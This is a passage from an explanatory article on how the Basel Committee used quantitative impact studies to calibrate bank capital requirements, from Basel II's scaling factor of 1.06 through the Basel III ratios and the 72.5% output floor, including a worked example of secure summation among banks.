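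Capital shortfalls are harder to protect, because most banks don't have one. In the March report, Group 1 banks had a shortfall of €0.8bn under the final rules, all of it in Tier 2 capital, and the figure for G-SIBs was zero. A reader can conclude that the whole shortfall belongs to Group 1 banks that are not G-SIBs, of which there were 72 in the full sample. Group 1 banks held more than €3,000bn of CET1 capital, so a shortfall this small could easily come from one or two of them. If fewer than four banks contributed to the figure, the US count rule would have required it to be left blank.

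The risk to the banks concerned is probably modest. An outsider still doesn't know which of the 72 they are, and the shortfall is only a calculation about 2028. But if a bank with a shortfall of its own knew that only one other bank had fallen short, it could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other bank's, to within the rounding.

G-SIBs are less anonymous than other banks because the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, publishes their names every year. Outsiders can therefore tell which banks the G-SIB averages cover, but not what each bank's figure would be under the future rules.

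### Adding up figures that nobody sees

These precautions protect banks from the readers of the results, but the Secretariat still holds every return. In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2012), Emmanuel Abbe, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed using secure multi-party computation to do without such a trusted collector. This branch of cryptography lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their own inputs.

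A sum is the simplest case. Suppose three banks hold 4, 12 and 9, and agree to keep only the last two digits of every result. Each pair of banks secretly picks a random number. One of the pair adds it to its figure and the other subtracts it:

| | Figure | Random numbers | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 4 | +37 +81 | 22 |
| Bank 2 | 12 | −37 +56 | 31 |
| Bank 3 | 9 | −81 −56 | 72 |

Bank 1 subtracts 100 from its result of 122 to get 22, and Bank 3 adds 200 to its result of −128 to get 72, so that both numbers fall between 0 and 99. The three published numbers add up to 125, and dropping the first digit gives the correct total, 25. The random numbers cancel out because each is added once and subtracted once. Nobody can work out Bank 1's figure of 4 from the 22 alone.

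Abbe, Khandani and Lo extended the approach to other statistics, including measures of concentration and correlations between institutions, and suggested indexes of bank capital and leverage as one use. The approach would suit the Committee's main averages, because a composite capital ratio needs only two sums, one for capital and one for RWA. It would also work for shortfalls, because each bank can calculate its own before the addition starts. Medians and box plots need more elaborate protocols because they require comparisons between banks.

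Even if the five banks used cryptography to calculate the total of 908 in secret, publishing it would still reveal the largest bank's figure to within 1%. Publishing another statistic can reveal more. The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares, and for these five banks it is about 0.98. Multiplying 0.98 by the square of 908 and taking the square root gives 899, even closer to the true figure of 900. The banks would still need rules about which results to release, and would have to build those rules into the protocol, because nobody could look at the figures and decide afterwards.

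The protocol also accepts whatever a bank enters. If Bank 2 typed 120 instead of 12, the total would be wrong and the published numbers would look as random as before. National supervisors could check each return before the bank masked it, much as they check returns now. But the Secretariat could no longer compare an odd figure with those of similar banks in other countries. It would also have no stored returns, so the banks would have to run the calculation again when the members asked a new question about a proposal.

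## How did impact studies set the numbers in Basel II?

The Basel Committee wanted Basel II to require about as much capital from the banking system as the old rules did. While writing the new rules, it changed its formulas several times and repeatedly asked banks for new figures. When a study showed that the rules would require much more capital, the members changed the formulas and tested them again.

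### The same total from new formulas

Under Basel I, the 1988 agreement that Basel II replaced, a loan to a company normally had a risk weight of 100%, whether the company was thriving or close to failure. Basel II made the weights depend much more on risk. The minimum ratio stayed at 8%, and the Basel Committee's *Overview of The New Basel Capital Accord* (2003) proposed no change to the definition of capital either, so the reform worked almost entirely through RWA. A bank could calculate its credit RWA in one of three ways:

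- Under the standardised approach, the Committee sets the weights, partly on the basis of ratings from outside agencies.
- Under the foundation internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default, and the Committee supplies most of the other inputs.
- Under the advanced IRB approach, the bank also estimates how much of each loan it would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe by then.

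In both IRB approaches, a formula written by the Committee turns these estimates into a capital requirement.

The Basel Committee's *To Participants in Quantitative Impact Study 2.5* (2001) gave two targets. The standardised approach should on average require as much capital as Basel I, and the foundation approach should offer "modest incentives", which in practice meant a slightly lower requirement. The discount gave banks a reason to pay for better risk measurement. The Committee's *Overview Paper for the Impact Study* (2002) repeated that the Committee did not seek a significant rise or fall in total required capital. These aims conflict a little, because the total falls as banks move to the discounted approaches.

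Keeping the old total probably spared the members an argument about how much capital the world's banks should hold. It also made the impact studies decisive, because nobody could work out the new total from the formulas alone. If a formula gives a weight of 40% to safe companies and 120% to risky ones, a bank with three-quarters of its loans in the safe class has an average weight of 60%, and a bank with the opposite mix has 100%. The total therefore depends on how banks would classify their borrowers.

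Basel II also added a requirement for operational risk, which Basel I had not covered separately. If that requirement came to 10% of the old total, the credit requirement had to fall by the same amount to leave the total unchanged.

### QIS 2 and QIS 2.5: an incentive in the wrong direction

In January 2001 the Committee published its second consultation paper on Basel II, with numbers informed by a small study the year before. In April it asked banks to apply the proposals to their own loans. According to the Committee's *Results of the Second Quantitative Impact Study* (2001), 138 banks from 25 countries took part. Of these, 127 gave complete figures for the standardised approach, but only 55 for the foundation approach and 22 for the advanced one.

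For large banks in the Committee's then 13 member countries, the standardised approach would have raised required capital, including capital for operational risk, by 18%, and the foundation approach would have raised it by 24%. Both figures were far above the target, and banks would have had to hold more capital if they adopted the more risk-sensitive foundation approach.

Loans to companies caused most of the problem. They made up 61% of large banks' existing requirement, and the foundation formula raised the requirement on them by 22%. Many banks blamed the formula's built-in multiplier of 1.56 and how quickly its risk weights rose with the probability of default.

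Some of the increase may have come from poor data. More than half of the increase for companies came from credit lines that borrowers had not yet drawn. Banks should have left out the lines they could cancel at any time, but some could not identify these and counted every line. Others assigned overly high default probabilities to borrowers without a rating. Some banks erred in the other direction by using a narrow definition of default, which made their borrowers look safer.

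The day after it published these results, the Committee asked large banks to test a set of possible changes. The main one was a flatter formula for companies, under which the weight rises more slowly with the probability of default. The changes would also let banks count more types of collateral and offset provisions, money already set aside for bad loans, against part of the requirement. The banks had less than a month to reply, and 38 did, including 35 that had taken part in QIS 2.

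The Basel Committee's *Results of Quantitative Impact Study 2.5* (2002) compared the two rounds. The table shows the change in required capital from Basel I to the foundation approach:

| Type of exposure | Share of Basel I requirement | QIS 2 | QIS 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 65% | +22% | −7% |
| Governments | 1% | +238% | +215% |
| Other banks | 8% | +49% | +47% |
| Households and small businesses | 26% | −28% | −37% |
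| All credit risk | 100% | +14% | −8% |
| Including operational risk | | +24% | +2% |

The Committee attributed the fall mainly to the flatter formula for companies, although the offset for provisions on specific bad loans also cut requirements by 12% on average. The comparison is rough, because QIS 2.5 left out securitisations, shareholdings and specialised lending, and some banks used newer data. Results still varied widely between banks. Requirements would have fallen by up to 35% for 24 of the 38 banks and risen by up to 52% for the other 14.

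By October 2002 the Committee had adopted a considerably flatter formula for lending to companies. Another reason it gave was that capital requirements would fluctuate less over the business cycle. If a recession doubles a borrower's probability of default, required capital rises less under a flatter formula than under a steeper one. The Committee also said the early studies had led it to reduce the standardised requirements for several kinds of household lending.

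### Sizing the operational-risk charge

The Committee originally wanted operational risk to account for 20% of required capital, but in June 2001, before it published the QIS 2 results, it decided that this was too much. The overall QIS 2 figures are therefore based on an assumed operational risk charge of 12% of the Basel I requirement for banks on the standardised approach and 10% for those on the IRB approaches.

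These percentages were working assumptions, and the Committee needed evidence on what banks lose through fraud, errors and system failures. It collected banks' records of individual losses and reported on them in January 2002, according to the Basel Committee's *Quantitative Impact Studies*. It started a second collection that June.

The simplest method in the April 2003 proposals set the requirement for operational risk at 15% of a bank's average annual gross income over three years. With an average gross income of €3bn, Bank A, the example bank, would need €0.45bn. That is about 11% of its original €4bn requirement, close to the share the Committee had assumed in QIS 2. The largest banks could instead use their own methods, and the Committee dropped a planned lower limit on the results.

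### QIS 3: the first test of the whole package

The earlier studies had each covered only part of the framework. In October 2002 the Basel Committee launched QIS 3, the first test of a complete set of proposed capital requirements. Banks had until 20 December to respond. The Committee says it expected more than 200 banks to take part and received figures from more than 350, in 43 countries.

The results led to another set of changes. *QIS3 results released by Basel Committee*, a report on the trade site Risk.net, listed the main ones:

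- The standardised weight for home mortgages fell to 35%. Under Basel I it was generally 50%.
- A lower weight than 150% became possible for overdue loans against which the bank had already made large provisions. In the April 2003 proposals, provisions of at least 20% of the loan bring the weight down to 100%.
- For operational risk, banks could use the size of their loans instead of gross income in retail and commercial banking. A bank that charges high interest to risky borrowers has a high gross income, but it does not necessarily make more errors, which is probably why the Committee added this option.

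The Committee then adjusted the banks' results for its changes to the proposals. The Basel Committee's *Supplementary Information on QIS3* (2003) showed that required capital for large banks in member countries would rise by 11% under the standardised approach and 3% under the foundation approach, and fall by 2% under the advanced approach. The more advanced approaches now required less capital, as intended. Among large banks that had calculated both the standardised and foundation approaches, the increases were 10% and 3%. The difference was much larger for smaller banks, whose required capital would rise by 1% under the standardised approach and fall by 19% under the foundation approach.

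The Committee concluded that the calibration was "broadly consistent" with its objectives. That was a generous description, since capital requirements rose 11% under the standardised approach, which was supposed to leave them unchanged. But the Committee thought the figures overstated the final requirements, partly because banks could not yet identify all the credit lines they could cancel. Few large banks were likely to choose the standardised approach anyway.

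The method of averaging also affected the totals. The Committee weighted large banks by their capital within each country, but then took a simple average across countries. Luxembourg counted as much as the United States, so the result did not show how much the whole system's capital would change. QIS 5 later weighted the countries by the capital of their banks.

John Hawke, who supervised national banks as US Comptroller of the Currency, called the test results "not reliable" in Institutional Investor's *Basel under threat*. He said banks lacked data and had misunderstood some of the rules, and he wanted another impact study before he agreed to Basel II.

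### Where the factor of 1.06 came from

After the 2003 consultation the Committee changed how the IRB formulas treated expected losses. A bank expects to lose some money on its loans even in an ordinary year, and it can estimate how much:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost in a default × amount owed at default

Suppose a bank has lent €100m to companies that each have a 1% probability of default, and that it would lose 40% of each defaulted loan. Its expected loss is €0.4m. The April 2003 version required capital for both expected and unexpected losses, so €0.4m of the requirement, equivalent to €5m of RWA, covered expected losses. The bank could offset some of this with provisions.

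The final text of June 2004 based risk-weighted assets in the internal ratings-based (IRB) approaches on unexpected losses only. Banks now compare their expected losses with their provisions separately and deduct any shortfall in provisions from capital. This comparison replaced the earlier treatment of provisions as Tier 2 capital. Together, these changes reduced required capital.

To offset the reduction, the Committee multiplied all credit RWA under the IRB approaches by 1.06. *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006) explains that the Committee based the size of the factor on the QIS 3 results, adjusted for the changes to the rules. Banks had submitted the QIS 3 data for a different version of the formulas, and the Committee acknowledged that some of its later analyses used approximations because it lacked some of the necessary data.

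The factor works like the multiplier of 0.94 in the two-bank example, except that it raises RWA and applies only to part of them. For a single bank with €50bn of credit RWA under the IRB approach and €10bn for market and operational risk:

| | Before the factor | After the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Credit RWA | €50bn | €53bn |
| Other RWA | €10bn | €10bn |
| Total RWA | €60bn | €63bn |
| Capital required at 8% | €4.8bn | €5.04bn |

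The total requirement rises by 5% rather than 6% because the factor does not apply to the other risks. The factor raises the requirement for each of the bank's IRB loans by the same proportion, which made it a convenient way to change the total without reopening the negotiations over each type of lending. The factor also slightly reduced the advantage of the IRB approaches, because it did not apply to loans under the standardised approach.

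In October 2002 the Committee warned that results in practice might differ from its field tests, and it proposed two safeguards for banks on the advanced methods. The banks would calculate their requirements under both the old and new rules for a year before the new ones took effect. After that, their required capital could not fall below 90% of the Basel I figure in the first year and 80% in the second. Basel III later introduced a permanent minimum of this general kind, called the output floor.

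### The US study

QIS 4 was a set of national exercises, run because several countries wanted newer figures than those from 2002. Germany, South Africa and the United States ran theirs in 2004, and Japan held a field test in 2005. The US study had the most serious consequences.

Four US agencies launched QIS 4 in October 2004 and received data from 26 institutions, 15 of which had taken part in QIS 3. The agencies asked only about the advanced approaches, the only ones they planned to introduce. They considered the data better than those from QIS 3, but no supervisor checked the submissions, and many banks were still building the systems they needed.

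*Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the three other agencies, reported that total required capital across the institutions would fall by 15.5%, and that half of them would see a fall of 26% or more. The median fall in required Tier 1 capital was 31%. The median falls were larger than the falls in the totals, so the biggest banks must on average have had smaller percentage reductions.

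The 15.5% takes into account the reserves that banks had set aside for losses. Without that adjustment the fall was 12.5%, and the agencies broke this figure down by type of exposure:

| Type of exposure | Change in required capital | Effect on the total, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, banks and governments | −21.9% | −7.4 |
| Home mortgages | −61.4% | −6.8 |
| Credit lines secured on homes | −74.3% | −4.6 |
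| Credit cards | +66.0% | +4.0 |
| Operational risk | new | +9.2 |
| Total, including other exposures | −12.5% | −12.5 |

The two kinds of home lending reduced the total by 11.4 points, almost as much as the whole net fall. The formulas, as banks applied them in 2004, gave the largest reductions to some of the American home loans whose losses were at the centre of the crisis that began in 2007.

The US study did not apply the 1.06 factor, but applying it would not have closed the gap. Even if the agencies had multiplied the entire requirement by 1.06, including the parts to which the factor does not apply, the requirement would still have fallen by about 7% instead of 12.5%.

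#### Different requirements for the same loan

The banks' estimates also varied widely. The average risk weight on home mortgages was 8.4% at the 25th percentile of banks and 24.0% at the 75th, so the bank at the 75th percentile would have needed almost three times as much capital per dollar of mortgages as the bank at the 25th. A risk-sensitive rule could have been working as intended if the first bank's mortgages were that much riskier.

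To find out, the agencies asked some of the banks for their estimates on the same large corporate loans, which several banks had financed together. The required capital still varied significantly, and some banks' figures tended to be consistently lower than the rest. The agencies repeated the test with precisely described mortgages, and the differences were still material. One example was a loan at least three years old for 80% of a home's value, with a rate fixed for the first five years, to a borrower with a credit score of 720.

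The agencies concluded that differences in data and methods mattered more than differences between portfolios. The framework required banks to use losses from bad years, but most had not done so. The rules also let banks choose among data sources and time periods, so some of the variation would remain even after every bank had finished its systems. Regulators measured this variation more systematically in later tests.

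#### Delay and safeguards

The agencies could not tell whether the study overstated or understated the capital that a finished Basel II would require. Many banks had too few years of data, and those years often included no recession, which made their loans look safer. But few banks could identify all the collateral and guarantees that would have lowered their requirements, and some made cautious estimates where they had no data.

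Timing also affected the results. Banks completed QIS 4 when the economy was healthy. It had been weaker during QIS 3, in which US banks' requirements fell by only 6%. The agencies estimated that requirements for some types of lending could rise or fall by 20% or more between the best and worst points of an economic cycle.

In April 2005 the agencies announced that they would do more analysis before proposing a rule. In September they set out a slower timetable with extra safeguards. Banks would still have to meet the existing US leverage ratio, which does not depend on their own estimates of risk, and supervisors would still have to intervene when a bank's capital fell too low. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described the safeguards as a response to the large reductions in the impact study. Eubanks (2006) told Congress in *The Basel Accords* that the European Union was already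 implementing Basel II in February 2006, while American banks still did not know how their regulators would apply it.

The agencies did not propose a new scaling factor in their summary and left open whether the formulas needed recalibration. The leverage ratio was a sensible response to what they had found, because a higher scaling factor would have raised total required capital without narrowing the differences between banks' requirements for the same loan.

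### QIS 5: keeping 1.06

QIS 5 supplied the data for the 2006 calibration review. Banks in 31 countries took part, including every member country except the United States. Limited data from the US study brought the sample to 382 banks. QIS 5 was the first of the Committee's studies to test the factor of 1.06 along with the other recent changes.

Even with the factor, required capital in member countries would fall by an average of 6.8% for large banks and 11.3% for smaller ones, under the approach each bank was most likely to use. Banks had a strong incentive to adopt the more advanced approaches. Among large banks that supplied figures for both, the foundation approach required 13.3% less capital than the standardised one. In a similar comparison, the advanced approach required 5.1% less than the foundation approach.

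If the Committee had applied its constant-capital target mechanically, it would have raised the factor. Assuming that IRB credit risk made up between 80% and 90% of large banks' new requirement, a factor of about 1.15 would have brought their total back to the Basel I level.

In May 2006 the Committee decided to keep the factor at 1.06 because QIS 5 gave it no firm basis for choosing another one. It concluded that the good economic conditions had influenced the results, but it could not measure by how much, and the data were still uncertain.

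There is a reasonable argument for this decision. Basel I requirements hardly react to the economy, but IRB requirements rise in a recession, when banks expect more borrowers to default. Suppose a bank always needs €4bn under Basel I, but under the IRB approach needs €3.6bn in a good year and €4.4bn in a bad one. The factor needed to match the two rules would be 1.11 in the good year and 0.91 in the bad one. No single factor can keep capital constant throughout the cycle, and the Committee had never specified which year's totals should match.

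The argument is weaker for mortgages in the US study, because their required capital fell by far more than the 20% swing that the agencies attributed to the cycle. The Committee said it expected supervisors to ensure that banks kept "a solid capital base throughout the economic cycle", and left supervisors to monitor capital requirements as the new rules took effect.

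## How were the Basel III capital requirements calibrated?

In September 2010 the GHOS agreed that banks should hold CET1 of at least 4.5% of RWA, plus a buffer of 2.5%. For Basel II, the Committee had aimed to keep total required capital unchanged. After the crisis its members considered that total too low, but an impact study cannot show how much higher it should be. They drew on the record of bank losses and on economic models to set a level, and used the QIS to estimate how much more capital banks would need to meet a given level.

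### What the new definitions left of banks' capital

The comprehensive study of 2010 used data from the end of 2009 and covered 263 banks in 23 jurisdictions, 94 of them in Group 1, the category for large banks. The Basel Committee calculated that the full Basel III rules would cut the average CET1 ratio from 11.1% to 5.7% for Group 1 banks and from 10.7% to 7.8% for Group 2 banks. Group 1 banks also fell short of 100% on both new liquidity ratios.

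The starting figures make the banks look better capitalized than they were, because they count common equity before any deductions. Basel III subtracts assets that are worth little when a bank is in trouble. For Group 1 banks, the deductions removed 41.3% of CET1. Goodwill alone removed 19.0%. It is the amount a bank paid for another company above the value of that company's net assets, and it cannot absorb losses. Deferred tax assets, which lower a bank's future tax bills only if it makes a profit, removed 7.0%, and stakes in other financial firms removed 4.3%.

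RWA rose as well, and much more for large banks than for small ones:

| Source of the increase in RWA, in percentage points | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives and similar trades whose counterparty may weaken or default | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Trading book rules | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| Items that banks now weight instead of deducting, or the reverse | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Securitisations outside the trading book | 1.7 | 0.1 |
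| Total (components rounded) | 23.0 | 4.0 |

The deductions alone would lower a ratio of 11.1% to 6.5%, and a 23% rise in risk-weighted assets would then lower it to 5.3%. The Committee's figure of 5.7% is a little higher, probably because it comes from the 74 Group 1 banks with complete data, while the figure for deductions covers 87. Either way, the new definition of capital caused most of the fall.

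An average of 5.7% is comfortably above 4.5%, but as with Banks A and B, one bank's surplus does not fill another's gap:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 shortfall at 4.5% | €165bn | €8bn |
| CET1 shortfall at 7% | €577bn | €25bn |
| Profits in 2009, after tax and before payouts | €209bn | €20bn |

The true shortfalls were probably larger, because the Committee left out some banks that were likely to have shortfalls but could not supply usable data. Leaving them out also raised the average ratios.

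The members could use these figures to see how much more capital banks would need at a higher requirement. Going from 4.5% to 7% meant Group 1 banks needed another €412bn, or about €165bn per percentage point. The next point would have required at least as much, because more banks fall short as the requirement rises.

The study influenced the design of the rules more than the level. In December 2009 the Committee had proposed a new requirement for losses on derivatives when a counterparty's credit weakens, with the result multiplied by five. In the spring of 2010 three financial industry associations, GFMA, BBA and ISDA, warned that this requirement alone might be a multiple of all the capital then required for trading books. They also objected to going straight from an impact study to final rules. The Committee dropped the multiplier, and the 7.6 points in the table exclude it. Banks had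 an obvious interest in complaining, but the number could be tested against their returns.

### Reading a level from past losses

The Committee set up a working group under Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to calibrate the level of the requirements. It published the group's findings as *Calibrating regulatory minimum capital requirements and capital buffers* (2010). The group called its method "top-down" because it started from the past losses of banks as a whole, whereas the bottom-up QIS started from the effect of each rule on each bank.

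The group first defined the minimum as the capital a bank needs for its creditors and trading partners to regard it as viable. It defined the buffer as the extra capital a bank needs to still be above that minimum after a severe downturn.

Nobody can observe how much capital creditors insist on, so the group used past losses as a substitute. Seven countries divided each bank's annual net income by its RWA and found the 99th percentile of losses, a result so bad that only one bank-year in a hundred is worse. This assumes that creditors want a bank to survive such a year. Among large banks, the median 99th-percentile loss across the countries' samples was about 4.0% of RWA, or 4.9% excluding samples in which even the 99th percentile was a profit. The highest was 8.66%.

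This is limited evidence for a world standard. Most of the samples had between 200 and 600 observations, and in a sample of 400 only about four observations lie beyond the 99th percentile. Banks usually calculate capital for much rarer events, such as the worst year in a thousand, which the group could not estimate. One country's histories covered 29 years and another's only five. The choice to measure losses over a single year also matters, because in the one country with quarterly data, losses over two years were 20% to 35% larger.

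To calibrate the buffer, the group could look directly at crises. It collected the results of 73 large banks in 14 countries from mid-2007 to the end of 2009. Of these, 53 made a profit over the whole period. The group concentrated on the banks that had lost money, and for ten of the countries it could measure each bank's worst run of quarters. The average peak loss was 5.4% of RWA and the median was 3.2%. Typical losses in earlier systemic crises, including those in the Nordic countries and Korea, were 4% to 5%.

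All these percentages use the old RWA, and Basel III raised RWA. In *How Were the Basel 3 Minimum Capital Requirements Calibrated?*, Hirtle (2011) notes only that the new RWA figures will tend to be higher. In the QIS, RWA rose by an average of 23% for Group 1 banks, so dividing the percentages by 1.23 roughly converts them to shares of new RWA.

| Evidence | Share of old RWA | Rough share of new RWA |
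|---|---|---|
| 99th-percentile annual loss, median | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| The same, without samples showing a profit | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| Peak loss in 2007–09, median loss-making bank | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Peak loss in 2007–09, average loss-making bank | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| Losses plus enough capital to keep lending | 7–12% | 5.7–9.8% |

On these figures, the 4.5% minimum slightly exceeds the 99th-percentile loss. The 2.5% buffer roughly covers the median peak loss among loss-making banks but is well below the average. *Using Crisis Losses to Calibrate a Regulatory Capital Buffer* (Hirtle, 2011) put typical crisis losses at 3% to 5.5% of old RWA and judged them generally consistent with a buffer of 2.5% to 5%. The upper end of that buffer range includes the countercyclical buffer, which national authorities add only when credit is growing too fast, so a bank that enters a crisis without it has a buffer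 of only 2.5%.

The last row of the table gives the group's estimate of the capital banks would have needed to absorb their losses and keep lending at a reasonable rate, which was 7% to 12% of old RWA. A government that wanted banks to support the economy during a crisis, and not just survive it, could have used the same paper to argue for a buffer more than twice as large. This estimate is less certain than the loss figures because it relies on assumptions about how fast lending should grow.

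The recorded losses may also be too low, because banks that failed drop out of the data, often before their worst quarter, and governments rescued others with capital and guarantees. However, banks under stricter rules might have taken fewer risks and lost less. The group said its work did not settle whether requirements should cover an average loss in a frequent crisis or the largest loss in a severe one.

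The leverage ratio has an even weaker statistical basis. The group looked for a level of Tier 1 capital to total assets that would have separated the banks that later got into severe trouble from the rest. It accepted any level that classified at least half of each set correctly, and found a range of 3% to 5%. It admitted that this test was arbitrary and undemanding. The governors chose 3% for a trial period. Their ratio also counts off-balance-sheet commitments, so the equivalent range on their measure would be lower. In the QIS, Group 1 banks had an average ratio of 2.8%, and a 3% minimum would have constrained 42% of them.

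### What a point of capital costs the economy

Economists on another working group asked when additional capital stops being worth its cost, and reported their results in the Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010).

The benefit of higher capital requirements is a lower chance of a banking crisis. Countries have had one every 20 to 25 years on average, which is a probability of 4% to 5% a year. The median estimate in the literature of a crisis's total cost is around 60% of one year's output if some of the damage is permanent, and around 20% if it is all temporary. Cutting the annual probability by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.6% of output every year in the first case and 0.2% in the second.

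The cost arises because banks fund themselves with more equity, which is dearer than debt, and charge borrowers more. The group estimated that each extra point on the capital ratio adds 0.13 percentage points to the interest rate on loans and lowers output by 0.09%. Dividing the cost by the benefit gives the break-even point:

0.09 ÷ 0.6 = 0.15 percentage points, or 0.09 ÷ 0.2 = 0.45 percentage points

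If a crisis has a 4.5% chance each year, the benefits of an extra percentage point of capital match its costs once it reduces that chance to 4.35%, or to 4.05% under the more cautious assumption. The first extra points reduce it most. In the group's models, raising the capital ratio from 7% to 8% lowers the probability of a crisis three times as much as raising it from 10% to 11%.

The cost estimate is deliberately high. It assumes that banks pass the full cost to borrowers and that investors do not accept lower returns from safer banks. If banks aimed for a return on equity of 10% instead of nearly 15%, loan rates would rise by only 0.07 percentage points. Even with the high estimate, the group found considerable room to raise requirements, but it warned against treating its report as support for a particular level.

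Money and Banking's *Setting Bank Capital Requirements* (2020) uses the study to estimate that costs and benefits balance at a capital ratio of 16% or more, against the 7% that the governors chose. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because the study counted all the equity that banks hold, including what they hold voluntarily, and divided it by risk-weighted assets (RWA) under the old definition. A requirement of 7% of new RWA corresponds to roughly 8.6% of old RWA, and most banks stay some way above their requirement. Adjusting for these differences narrows the gap, but most of it remains.

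Banks that have to raise their capital ratios quickly may cut lending in the short term. The Macroeconomic Assessment Group's *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) estimates that each percentage-point increase in the ratio, phased in over four years, would lower GDP by at most about 0.19%, with the low point four and a half years after the start. This estimate is more relevant to the timetable for raising requirements than to their final level.

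### The bargain of September 2010

The governors had the QIS results when they made their decisions, but the public had not yet seen them. The Committee reviewed the results and the economic studies on 14 and 15 July, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress on regulatory reform package* (2010). On 26 July the GHOS agreed on the definition of capital and most of the design, and left the main ratios for September. The GHOS took the QIS into account, according to the Basel Committee's *The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision reach broad agreement* (2010). Germany reserved its position until it had seen the numbers.

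In the first week of September, the Committee discussed a 6% minimum, a 3% conservation buffer and a further 3% countercyclical buffer, according to a German newspaper cited in Business Standard's *Global regulators reach Basel capital ratio compromise*. Franz-Christoph Zeitler, vice-president of the Bundesbank, then told reporters that the members had found a compromise. ForexLive reported that the original number had come from the Secretariat and that the press expected a Tier 1 ratio of 9%.

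The newspaper did not specify whether its 6% referred to Tier 1 capital. If it did, the compromise cut each buffer by half a point and left the minimum unchanged. The BIS's final table, *Calibration of the Capital Framework*, lists a 6% minimum for Tier 1 and buffers of 2.5% each instead of 3%. Zeitler also indicated that the best capital would have to make up 75% to 80% of Tier 1, and the final 4.5% minimum for that capital is exactly 75% of 6%.

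The loss data can't settle whether the buffer should be 2.5% or 3%. Both are within the range that Hirtle considered consistent with experience, so the choice between them must have come from the negotiation. The QIS implies that half a percentage point of CET1 amounted to at least €80bn for large banks, which helps explain why negotiators argued over it.

The governments' positions followed their banks' interests fairly closely. Business Standard, citing people involved in the talks, reported that France and Germany led the effort to soften the December 2009 proposals and that the United States, Switzerland and Britain resisted. Many German public-sector banks relied on "silent participations", non-voting investments that most Committee members did not consider good enough to count as core capital. The German banking association warned that its members might need €105bn. The Committee compromised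 here too, and the final agreement lets certain instruments of banks that are not joint-stock companies lose their status gradually over ten years, which probably helped some of the German public-sector banks.

According to euinside's *Basel III requires from banks more capital for more security*, the timetable was also a compromise between American and British pressure for speed and a German wish for a longer transition. The minimum rose in steps from 2013 to 2015, and the buffer from 2016 to 2019. The QIS had a more direct use here. *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010), the Basel Committee's announcement of the new ratios, mentions the preliminary QIS results only where it explains the transition. It says large banks would need a significant amount of new capital, and should be able to get it by keeping profits and issuing shares at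 a reasonable pace.

Before the crisis, large banks kept about two-thirds of their profits on average. At that rate, Group 1 banks would have kept about €140bn of the €209bn they earned in 2009, so they would have needed, roughly estimated, a little over four years to cover their €577bn shortfall. A longer period was reasonable because a bank with a shortfall cannot use the profits of a bank without one, and growing banks need capital for new loans, but it did not have to last until 2019.

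Banks moved towards the new minimums faster than the timetable required. The Basel Committee (2012) reported that by June 2011 the average CET1 ratio of Group 1 banks under the full rules was 7.1%, and their combined shortfall against the 4.5% minimum had fallen to €38.8bn. The sample had changed slightly, but not enough to explain such a large drop.

The evidence showed that the old minimum of 2% was far too low and pointed to a total requirement in the upper single digits or above. The members bargained within that range and settled near the bottom, at 7%. A commentator in Brookings' *Another big step forward for the Basel III bank capital proposals* considered 7% slightly low but far better than the 2% to 3% that had effectively applied before.

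### The output floor: a fixed budget again

The 2010 agreement left the banks' own risk models largely in place. Banks with similar loans could still report very different RWA, as the American agencies had found in QIS 4. In December 2017 the Committee limited these differences with an output floor, which prevents a bank's RWA from falling below 72.5% of the amount calculated under the standardised approaches.

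Take two banks that would each have RWA of €200bn under standard weights. Bank E's models bring this down to €110bn, and Bank F's to €150bn. The table shows the RWA that each would have to use at different levels of the floor:

| Floor | Lowest RWA allowed | Bank E | Bank F |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | €110bn | €150bn |
| 60% | €120bn | €120bn | €150bn |
| 70% | €140bn | €140bn | €150bn |
| 72.5% | €145bn | €145bn | €150bn |
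| 75% | €150bn | €150bn | €150bn |
| 90% | €180bn | €180bn | €180bn |

With the floor at 72.5%, Bank E's RWA rise by €35bn. At a Tier 1 target of 8.5%, it needs €12.3bn of capital instead of €9.4bn, an increase of almost a third. Bank F needs no extra capital until the floor passes 75%. A country with many banks like E will therefore contest every 2.5-point step in the floor, since each one changes such a bank's requirement by about €0.4bn, while a country whose banks mostly resemble F can accept a stricter floor.

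The Committee originally floated a range of 60% to 90% for the floor, according to *Runners and riders for the Basel race*, a tongue-in-cheek preview of the negotiation in GlobalCapital. The Committee was also rewriting the standard weights, so the effect of any given percentage depended on the new weights. If the members cut all standard weights by 5%, a floor of 72.5% would require only as much capital as a floor of 68.9% had before. A delegation that lost the argument about the floor could try to recover some of the difference by negotiating the weights.

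In 2016 the GHOS instructed the Committee to finish the reforms without significantly increasing overall capital requirements. This target resembled the fixed total of Basel II, and it made the impact study decisive again. If the floor raised the total, the Committee had to lower requirements elsewhere. One way it did this was to remove the factor of 1.06 on credit RWA under the IRB approaches, which it had kept in 2006. Removing the factor lowers those RWA by 5.7%.

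The cumulative study tested the whole package on end-2015 data from 248 banks. The Basel Committee concluded that the reforms would not significantly increase overall requirements, although the effects varied among banks. It collected the data while it was still writing the rules, and published the results and the final rules on the same day.

The data could thus show whether a package stayed within the budget, but not that the floor had to be 72.5%, because a lower floor with higher standard weights, or a higher floor with lower ones, might have produced the same total. The mandate did not define "significantly" either. The final number is halfway between 70% and 75%, which looks like a compromise between two sides. The members' real disagreement was about which banks should face higher requirements, and an average doesn't help much to settle that, because it can stay flat while Bank E's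 requirement rises by a third.

### The market-risk rules, calibrated twice

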